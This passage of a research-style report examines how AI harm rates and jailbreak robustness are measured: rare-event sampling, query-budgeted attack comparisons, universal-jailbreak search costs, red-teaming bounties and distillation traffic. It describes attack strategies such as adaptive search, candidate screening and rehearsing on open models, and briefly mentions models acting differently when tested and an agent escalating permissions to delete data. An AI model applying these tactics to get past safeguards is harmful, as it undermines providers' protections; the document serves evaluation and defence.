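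The smallest failure rate Kim and colleagues measured was about 1.7 in 10,000, for gpt-oss-20b with 24 answers per problem. Their title refers to "five-nines" reliability, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but they measured no rate that low. Where a million samples contained no failures, they reported an upper limit of 5.3 in a million, using the same kind of zero-failure bound that plain sampling provides. They expect their method to save few samples when a model's failures are spread widely.

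### What access the methods need

| Method | Access needed | Is black-box access enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Prompts and responses | Yes |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Prompts and responses, with known input probabilities | Yes |
| Splitting over prompts | Prompts and responses, with a graded score | Yes |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by judge score | Control of generation, to continue partial responses | Only if the service allows this |
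| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by activations | Control of generation and activations | No |
| Splitting over activations | Activations and the weights of the output layer | No |
| Importance sampling with altered activations | Weights, and token probabilities from both versions of the model | No |
| Importance sampling with a retrained copy | Weights, and token probabilities from both versions of the model | No |

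A developer can use all of these methods on its own model. An outside auditor with black-box access can use two of the rare-event methods, but those two were tested on mathematical mistakes and runaway output, not on harmful responses. To use either one to estimate the rate of harmful responses, the auditor would need a set of prompts in which failures cluster or a judge whose scores rise gradually.

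Some services let users write the beginning of a response and have the model continue it, which would make the score-based Weighted Ensemble possible. This version was roughly as accurate as Angell and colleagues' method or better on the three StrongREJECT categories, but worse than plain sampling on the toxic stories. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only the ability to start a response and see next-token probabilities. An auditor would still depend on the developer for that access.

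### Harm that the proposal misses

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. Suppose the proposal in the earlier example produced response A half the time and response B only once in a million. In 1,000 samples, the auditor would almost certainly never see B. Each A would have a weight of 0.00004, and the estimate would be about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true p. The measured error would be only about 3%, because the harmful responses in the sample would all have the same weight.

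One run in 1,000 would include B, with a weight of 80, and the estimate would jump to 8%. The estimate is still unbiased because its average across all runs is correct, but an auditor usually has only one run.

Yang and colleagues point out that the effective sample size, a standard check, has the same limitation. It falls when the observed weights are uneven, but it can stay high even when the proposal distribution misses a whole group of events.

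Liu and colleagues set up two proposal-based methods, including Angell and colleagues', for stories above a high toxicity threshold. They then lowered the threshold, so more stories counted as toxic, and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, both methods' estimates were about 60% too low, while the activation-based Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by no more than about 2%. An auditor could build a new proposal for the wider definition, but only after learning that the first one had missed something.

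A signal that is too narrow can miss some harmful cases and make the estimate too low. A broader signal reduces this risk but wastes some samples on harmless cases. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A broad signal would favour every delete command, including those that fail for lack of permission. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the method tolerates a broad signal, though the error grows with the mismatch.

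Auditors can also mix in samples from the original distribution. Kim and colleagues draw 10% to 50% of their inputs this way. If a share λ comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 1/λ, so a 10% share caps weights at 10. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models at each token, which limits the weights much less because the cap multiplies with every token. With an even blend, it reaches 1,024 after ten tokens.

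Even with a limit on the weights, the auditor finds missing kinds of harm no faster than by plain sampling. In the example, if 10% of the 1,000 samples came from the original, the chance of including B would be less than 1%. Weighted Ensemble does better here because it would still give 500 of the 1,000 samples to the ordinary group, where an unexpected kind of harm could be. But its best measured efficiency gain on the toxic stories was only about twofold.

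Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to measure harms that the proposal distribution can produce, but not the number needed to rule out harms it misses. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that no missed kind of harm has a probability above 1 in 100,000 still needs 300,000 harm-free samples from the original model, by the rule of three.

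## Automated tests of adaptive attackers under a fixed budget

The rule of three, the 58-to-1 ratio and the rare-event estimates all assume that prompts come from a fixed distribution. An adaptive attacker violates that assumption and, after a few queries, may be sending prompts that the auditor's sample would almost never include.

### Why the exchange rate fails against a search

Suppose a model accepts only a million different prompts, numbered in order. One of them always gets a harmful response and the others never do, so the average p is one in a million. An attacker who picks prompts at random needs a million queries on average, and has a 0.002% chance of succeeding within 20 queries.

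Suppose each harmless response also reveals whether the bad prompt has a higher or lower number. An attacker who always sends the middle remaining prompt halves the number of candidates with each query and reaches the bad prompt within 20 queries.

By the 58-to-1 ratio, an auditor needs 1,168 clean queries to show that an attacker with 20 tries has at most a 5% chance of success. A random test of that size would come back clean 99.9% of the time. The bound on the average p would be valid, and the auditor's conclusion would be correct for the random attacker. The auditor would be wrong to apply the same bound to the searching attacker, who doesn't sample at random and always succeeds.

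Real responses give away much less than half of the answer, but a search can work with far weaker hints:

| What each harmless response rules out | Queries needed, at most |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt just sent | 1,000,000 |
| 1% of the remaining prompts | about 1,400 |
| 10% of the remaining prompts | about 130 |
| Half of the remaining prompts | 20 |

The auditor can run the same search as the attacker and find the bad prompt just as quickly. But if that search fails, others might still succeed. Researchers therefore give several known attacks a fixed number of queries and report how often each one succeeds.

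### Counting queries to the target

Published success rates are hard to compare because different researchers allow different numbers of queries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 11 published attacks with the same query limit for each. It counts "target calls", meaning queries to the model under attack. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up queries all count, and ten responses returned in one batch count as ten. Testing on each request stops at the first success.

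The budget is counted in queries because every black-box attack has to query its target, whereas only some attacks use other models as well. Rate limits and bans also restrict how many queries an attacker can make. Outsiders can also count queries, but they can only guess how much computation a commercial model uses for each response.

Three of the attacks use a short list of fixed templates, one is best-of-N sampling, and seven have a second language model write or revise the prompts. The attacks were limited to 100 queries per request in the main test, on GPT-4o and four open models, and to 20 in a second test that included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Calls to the second language model did not count towards these limits, but He and colleagues recorded them separately.

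### How the ranking changes with the budget

The table shows the success rates of five of the attacks, averaged across the five models in the main test. The rates are for the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public collection.

| Attack | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries | 30 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
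| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM ranked first at every budget, but the order of the other attacks changed with the number of queries. PAIR, which revises its prompt after each response, was last of eight attacks with one query, third with five and sixth with 100. It ranked above best-of-N with five queries but well below it with 100.

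PAIR's early rise shows how much adapting can raise an attacker's success rate. If PAIR had kept drawing prompts from the same distribution as its first one, its success rate after five queries could have been at most about 4%, and lower if some requests were harder than others, but it reached 29.8%. The same calculation for best-of-N gives a maximum of 38%, and best-of-N stayed below it, as independent tries must on average.

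By 100 queries, however, best-of-N, which ignores the model's responses, had overtaken every attack except ReNeLLM. These automated searches are therefore much less efficient than the halving search, at least with the small helper models that He and colleagues used. One reason may be that some models' refusals contain little information. On a second collection of requests, AutoDAN-Turbo, another attack that uses the responses, succeeded on 92% against Llama-3.1-8B but on only 16% against gpt-oss-120b. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models' nearly identical refusals gave it little information. Best-of-N, which does not use this information, fell only from 96% to 71%.

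When He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times, the overall pattern held but the intervals of some attacks overlapped, so small gaps in the table mean little. A single automated judge scored all of these results, so some of the rise at larger budgets may be false positives.

On newer models, several of the older attacks did much worse. The second test used a stricter judge and 20 queries per request:

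| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

ReCode is a new attack that He and colleagues built from inexpensive parts of existing ones. An auditor who ran only the other three attacks on GPT-5 would have found that none succeeded on more than half of the requests, but ReCode succeeded on 85%, with an average of about seven queries per request. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a simpler version of ReCode succeeded on 57% of requests, more than the full version did. Claude's filter blocked 40% of the full version's queries and 15% of the simpler version's. A success rate at a fixed budget is therefore a lower limit on what attackers can achieve, and a new attack can raise it.

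### The price of a reusable jailbreak

An attacker who wants help with a long project needs a universal jailbreak, which works on many requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding one. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, drew 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random from more than 100 million combinations of known techniques and tested them on requests about five kinds of attack: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these domains.

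The candidates are fixed in advance, and the team left out attacks that revise their prompts against a live model. The only adaptive step is the choice of which candidates to keep testing. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds

The attacker needs a statistical test to establish that a candidate is reliable. Telling a success rate of 85% from one of 75% takes 103 attempts, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a candidate and an 80% chance of accepting a good one. Timm and colleagues compare two ways of testing candidates. A "blind" attacker makes all 103 attempts on every candidate. A screening attacker first makes eight attempts, and makes the other 95 only if at least four succeed.

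In an invented example, an attempt costs two cents, one candidate in ten passes the screen, and one in 200 is universal. The screening attacker averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, so testing 200 candidates takes 3,500 attempts and costs $70. The blind attacker makes 20,600 attempts and spends $412. Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate if the successful candidates are near copies of each other, because a model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses.

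Their estimates for four models, tested in June and July 2026, were:

| Model | Attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Screening | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5 | Blind | $719 | over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Screening | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blind | $3,300 | over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
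| Claude Fable 5 | Either | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Either | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Screening made the search about 5 to 11 times cheaper, and using fewer screening attempts would have saved slightly more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median cost across the domains was $393 with eight screening attempts and $285 with three. The models ranked the same at every setting the team tried.

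The report's summary gives lower figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each is the total spending on that model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which was 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. All the figures are averages over a random search, so about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending a tenth of the average.

"Over $14,200" means the team found no universal jailbreak. They used the rule of three to calculate how common such jailbreaks could still be, and from that the lowest plausible average cost of finding one. The limit is the same for both robust models, so it can't be used to tell which is safer. It also applies only to random draws from this set of techniques, and someone with a better method might spend much less. Timm and colleagues say that attacks that search against a live model can be especially effective on the most robust targets,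 though each search costs more.

The judge may have missed some successful jailbreaks. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. It missed a third of the harmful biology responses. At that rate, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% mark, which could partly explain the empty biology column. But the judge also missed 27% of the harmful responses about explosives, where several jailbreaks still passed, and ten biology jailbreaks passed on the older Grok 4.3. So the judge probably misses a smaller share of the harmful responses that the strongest jailbreaks produce.

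The attacker's test of reliability takes about 100 queries, while the auditor's takes 300,000 to establish a bound of 1 in 100,000.

### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Developers report some tests of this kind in their system cards, mostly for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from the card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model. In a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 controlled a web browser, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will meet, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share in which an attack succeeds would be 2.3%. Attackers choose their scenarios, so the bound does not cover a new kind of attack.

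Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026). But when Anthropic tested it for direct misuse as a coding and computer-use agent, without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Attackers face the whole service, including its safeguards, so their success rate may differ from the rate in a test of the model without safeguards. The difference can be small, as it was for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where most attacks that worked without safeguards still worked with them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model that Anthropic sells. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for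 Mythos 5.2. In those fields, a success rate measured on one version is a poor guide to the rate on the other.

Anthropic also writes that it found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" of Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards. The strength of that result depends on how many separate searches the testers ran and how many queries each search could use.

### What a query count leaves out

An attacker can replace queries with other work, such as calls to a helper model. To succeed on 60% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one query per request and PAIR needed up to 13, but ReNeLLM averaged 17 helper calls and PAIR averaged seven. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed four queries and 30 helper calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed up to 82 queries and 20 helper calls. No attack needed both the fewest queries and the fewest helper calls at every level of success.

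An attack's success also depends on its helper. When He and colleagues replaced one 7-billion-parameter helper with another of the same size, one attack's average success rate on the second collection rose from 28% to 49%. They kept the helpers small to make the comparison fair, but a real attacker can use a much stronger one, and the query count would not reflect the difference.

The count also excludes practice on open models. In the example with a million prompts, an attacker with a similar open model could run the whole search on that model and send only the resulting prompts to the commercial service. If each of these prompts had an independent 10% chance of working there, sending ten would give the attacker about a 65% chance of at least one success, and the provider would see only those ten queries.

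Queries also differ in price. At Fable 5.2's list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a query with 1,000 input tokens costs about 3 cents if the output is 500 tokens long and about 81 cents if it is 20,000.

Some researchers therefore measure computation instead. Two 2026 papers cited by He and colleagues, one by Ehghaghi and colleagues and the other by Wang and colleagues, add up the arithmetic operations used by the target, the attacker's models and the judge. Testers can use the total to compare attacks that divide their effort differently, and can count an attacker's practice on other models. Measuring computation also suits open models, which an attacker can run privately with no provider to limit the queries.

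He and colleagues object that these resources are not interchangeable. Two attacks can use the same amount of computation while one sends many more queries to the target and is much more likely to get the attacker banned. Providers of closed models also generally keep the number of operations per response secret. Both objections are strongest for commercial services, where queries are the one resource the provider can observe and restrict. Queries limit an attacker who has plenty of hardware but few accounts, while computation is the main limit on someone attacking an open model. A test that reports both figures is therefore useful for assessing more kinds of attacker.

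Neither unit includes what the attacker already knows. An experienced tester on Timm and colleagues' team chose another 500 candidates by hand from the same techniques, without tailoring them to any model. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the tester's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random candidates. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. At those rates, an attacker on Grok 4.5 would need to try one or two of the tester's candidates on average to find one that is universal in at least one domain, instead of about 16 random ones.

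## Human red-teaming campaigns: attempts, hours and breaks found

Automated tests mostly recombine existing attacks. To find new ones, developers pay people to attack their models, a practice known as red-teaming. Anthropic has published detailed counts from several such campaigns against its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen requests and responses and block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block.

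### Two campaigns with opposite verdicts

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a campaign in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version. It opened that version to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The first entrants to get answers to all eight did so on the sixth and seventh days. There were four, one of them a team of two, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total. It judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

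| | Prototype | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Chats | not reported | over 300,000 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |
| 95% upper bound on a participant's chance of finding one | 1.6% | 1.4% |

The bounds in the last row were calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method, counting each participant as one trial. They are nearly the same for both systems, although participants broke one and apparently not the other. If the systems were equally strong and every hour of work was equally likely to produce the one universal jailbreak, there was a 55% chance that it would be found in the second campaign. The results therefore don't show that the lighter version was weaker.

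A single success disproves a claim that no universal jailbreak exists. If the challenge had closed after five days, Anthropic would have had a second result with no universal jailbreak, based on perhaps 200,000 chats, but participants found one in the next two days.

More attempts only partly explain this, since total hours rose by less than a quarter. Getting the model to answer eight questions is easier than getting it to answer ten, and the lighter filters may have let more through. An automatic grader also told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have updated them once it noticed an attack.

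Single answers were much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, so a test that finds no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that an attacker who needs only one answer would fail. Anthropic's chart of the challenge shows 339 people passing the first question. Anthropic also gives 339 as the number of participants, so that number may leave out people who never passed the first question. In a separate automated test of the lighter version, 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers.

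### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic published a second generation of the filters in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four systems. The first is the team's own implementation of the first-generation design, which checks requests and responses separately. The second has one filter that reads each response together with its request. The third has two stages, with a first filter that uses less computation and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The fourth is the production version, whose first stage reads the model's internal activations. The production version refused 0.05% of real traffic and, according to Anthropic, adds about 1% to the computation required.

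Participants again had eight questions. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They counted it as universal if it did so for all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% upper bound per 100,000 | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
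| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Single filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 2.4 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. With one event, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% upper bound on the event rate of 4.74 divided by the number of attempts, which here is 2.4 in 100,000. This is almost five times the observed rate, because a rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain.

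The production version has the lowest observed rate, but the two-stage filter has the lowest upper bound because it was tested on almost three times as many queries. Even the difference between the production version and the first-generation design could be chance. If both had the same underlying rate, the production version would still do this well or better about 15% of the time. The evidence for the newer designs is stronger when all three are pooled. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the chance of a result that good would be about 4.5% if they were no better than the first generation.

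For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made participants more effective, in which case the filters improved more than the counts indicate. But the new questions could also have been harder to get answered.

### Why the attempts are not independent

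The bound of 2.4 in 100,000 would be correct if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. But the participants adapted their attacks, so a late attempt could be far more likely to succeed than an early one. The public challenge fits this pattern, since all four successful entrants finished in the last two of the seven days. The chance of that would have been less than 1% if they had been equally likely to finish on any day. Some of the delay may have been because Anthropic announced the main prizes only on the third day.

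A high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that someone developed over many queries and can reuse, so a count of vulnerabilities is also different from a count of harmful responses. The rate of 0.005 per thousand describes how often people discovered such strategies. The harm probability, p, of a query that uses one may be close to 1. Multiplying 2.4 in 100,000 by a service's daily traffic therefore doesn't give a valid estimate of harmful responses.

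Counting people instead of queries gives a much weaker bound. Suppose 100 people, each working alone, made the 198,000 attempts, and one of them found the vulnerability. The 95% upper bound on a similar person's chance of finding one would be 4.7%. At that rate, 60 more people would have a 94% chance of finding at least one more vulnerability.

Even a correct bound on the discovery rate applies only to attackers like those in the campaign. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage filter without finding a universal jailbreak. If the queries had been independent, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 0.5 discoveries per 100,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

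### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its own experts take to break a system. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability on the first system, but more than seven hours and a newly developed jailbreak to break the second. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI estimates that the expert effort required rose roughly 40-fold.

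That ratio comes from one search on each system. If an expert's chance of success stayed constant from minute to minute, these two times would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second system was very probably harder to break, but how much harder is uncertain. The ten-minute figure also depends on someone having already published a working attack.

The comparison covers one of the best-defended kinds of request, and progress elsewhere was much smaller. AISI found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology. Experts broke open-weight models very quickly, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. More capable models were not noticeably more resistant, and differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation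 in how well models withstood attacks from a public competition.

AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, and the jailbroken systems answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

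OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent's account of the card, AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and added mitigations, but AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks.

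These times don't show whether safeguards got stronger or weaker after 2025, because the 2026 figures are for hacking and the seven-hour figure is for biology. The newspaper also doesn't report whether the six-hour attack was universal.

### What a failed campaign would show

With a team that nearly always succeeds, a failure would be informative. How informative depends on two rates in Kaur's analysis. One, q₁, is the chance that a campaign breaks a model with an elevated risk. The other, q₀, is the chance that it breaks a model with an acceptable risk. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

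(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. The rates below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Breaks unsafe models | Breaks safe models | Failed campaigns | Odds of "unsafe" divided by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 10% | 3 | 729 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 |
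| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, one failed campaign would lower an auditor's estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. To get the same 3.17 bits from a benchmark that must distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, the auditor would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response. In the last row, the team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, so its failure carries no information about whether the model is safe. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a team's failure informative.

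Treating one campaign as equivalent to 4,400 benchmark prompts needs some care, because the two tests measure different things. The benchmark distinguishes between two low rates of harmful responses. The campaign distinguishes models that a skilled team breaks nine times in ten from models that it breaks one time in ten, and the second kind counts as safe. Three failed campaigns would make it very unlikely that a model is of the first kind, but they would be poor evidence that the team's chance of success is below 5%. Good evidence of that takes 59 failed campaigns, as with any adaptive attacker.

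An auditor also has to measure q₁, which Kaur says requires a positive control, a reference model known to be unsafe. Few developers report such a test. To show with 95% confidence that a team breaks at least 90% of unsafe models, the team would have to break 29 out of 29. Breaking five out of five would give a lower bound of only 55%. Assuming a q₀ of 10%, one failed campaign would divide the odds that a model is unsafe by nine if q₁ were 90%, but would only halve them if q₁ were 55%. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, in which case the rate measured on the reference model would overstate how much a failed campaign lowers the odds.

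The rate for safe models, q₀, is even harder to measure, because someone has to know that a model is safe. AISI's team has broken every system it has tested, so q₁ seems to be high, but there is no unbroken system to use as the safe reference. Reporting the hours each break took is useful because they can distinguish a well-defended system from a poorly defended one, which a yes-or-no result from this team cannot do.

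Anthropic's first-generation design can serve as a rough positive control for the later bounty campaigns. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At the same rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, and none 32% of the time. Finding no universal jailbreak for the production version therefore lowers the odds that it is as weak as its predecessor by a factor of about three at most, which is about half as many bits of evidence as Kaur's invented campaign provides.

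### Hours or queries

Systems can rank differently when measured by hours instead of queries. The single filter and the two-stage filter had almost the same number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries, so by that measure the cheaper two-stage filter was about as robust. But participants took an average of 33 hours to find a vulnerability in the two-stage filter, less than they took for the single filter. The one universal jailbreak of the single filter took 100 hours.

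A campaign's hours can be counted in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the total of 1,736 hours from server logs divided into five-minute blocks, which presumably leaves out time spent planning away from the service. The person who found the production version's one vulnerability estimated that it took them 30 hours. An attacker would care about the 30 hours, while the 1,736 hours measure the whole group's work for one discovery.

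Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest "minimum discovery time" of the four systems. This comparison favours the production version, because the minimum of one search time tends to be longer than the minimum of 13. They prefer the rate per query as their main measure because the number of vulnerabilities found and the time to the first one both depend heavily on how much testing a system receives.

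Queries are easier to count, but the totals depend on which ones are included. The bounty totals include only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using their free access for other purposes. Participants sent about 114 queries per logged hour to the production version, and about 81 chats per hour in the public challenge. Few people could write and read that much, so many of these attempts were probably scripted or slight variations of earlier ones, which count the same as queries that test a new idea.

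An "attempt" can also be a whole conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model withstands an adaptive attacker who has n attempts, each of which can run over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. These results can't be compared with counts of single queries unless we know how many turns each attempt took. The results are for the model without its production safeguards.

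Hours reflect a skilled person's effort more closely than queries do, but automation makes them less reliable, since an expert can leave a script running overnight. A campaign report should therefore give both hours and queries, along with the number of people and their experience. At the bounty participants' pace of 114 queries an hour, the seven hours that AISI's expert needed would come to about 800 queries. The provider would have to recognise the attack within that many queries to stop it.

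## Traffic on deployed services: how many queries attackers have sent

Providers limit how fast each account can send queries, and close accounts that look suspicious. An attacker's query budget therefore depends partly on how well they get around these controls, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). The best records of how many queries attackers send concern companies that copied commercial models. People looking for harmful responses face different obstacles, so those numbers need some adjustment before they can be applied to jailbreaking.

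### What rate limits restrict

A rate limit caps how much one customer can use a model in a given period. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic typically cap both requests per minute and tokens per minute, and raise the caps in steps, called tiers, as a customer spends more. The customer has to stay under every cap. For example, an account limited to 1,000 requests and 300,000 tokens a minute can complete only 200 queries a minute if each query uses 1,500 tokens, counting the request and the response.

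Limits differ between models and tiers, so this table uses round numbers:

| Queries per minute on one account | Time for 10,000 queries | Time for 3 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 42 days |
| 200 | 50 minutes | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 1 minute | 5 hours |

Hughes and colleagues made at most 10,000 tries per request in their best-of-N experiments. An auditor needs 3 million queries without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. Under a limit of 50 queries a minute, the attacker would finish in an afternoon, while the auditor would need six weeks. A rate limit therefore hinders the auditor more than the attacker. The attacker can also open more accounts under false names, which an honest auditor can't do.

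### Campaigns to copy models

The largest counts of unauthorised queries come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the responses of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. The company counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

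In June 2026 Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, which ran from April to June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (Kanchwala) reports that the campaign sent over 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, an average of about 1.6 million a day. The two periods overlap, so the counts can't be added, and some of the difference may be traffic that Anthropic traced to Alibaba only later.

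Anthropic also gave the number of accounts for several shorter periods. Dividing exchanges by accounts gives very different averages:

| Traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | over 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
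| Zhipu, ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |

On its busiest day, Alibaba sent about as many queries as an auditor needs for a bound of one in a million. Its accounts averaged 860 queries each that day, fewer than one a minute, and a single account at that pace would take more than nine years to send that many. An account limited to 50 queries a minute could send the February average of 670 in under 14 minutes. Averages can hide bursts, but these companies seem to have got their volume from the number of accounts rather than the speed of each one.

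When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns in support of US export controls on chips. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, observations from other companies. Some of the traffic was not extraction in the narrow sense. According to Anthropic, the requests Moonshot relayed came from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days as the 770,609, and Zhipu used most of those to clean up responses it had already collected.

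Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the reported numbers as small compared with all the synthetic data that developers generate through US companies' services. It also calls quantity a crude measure of impact, because training on another model's responses sometimes makes the student model worse.

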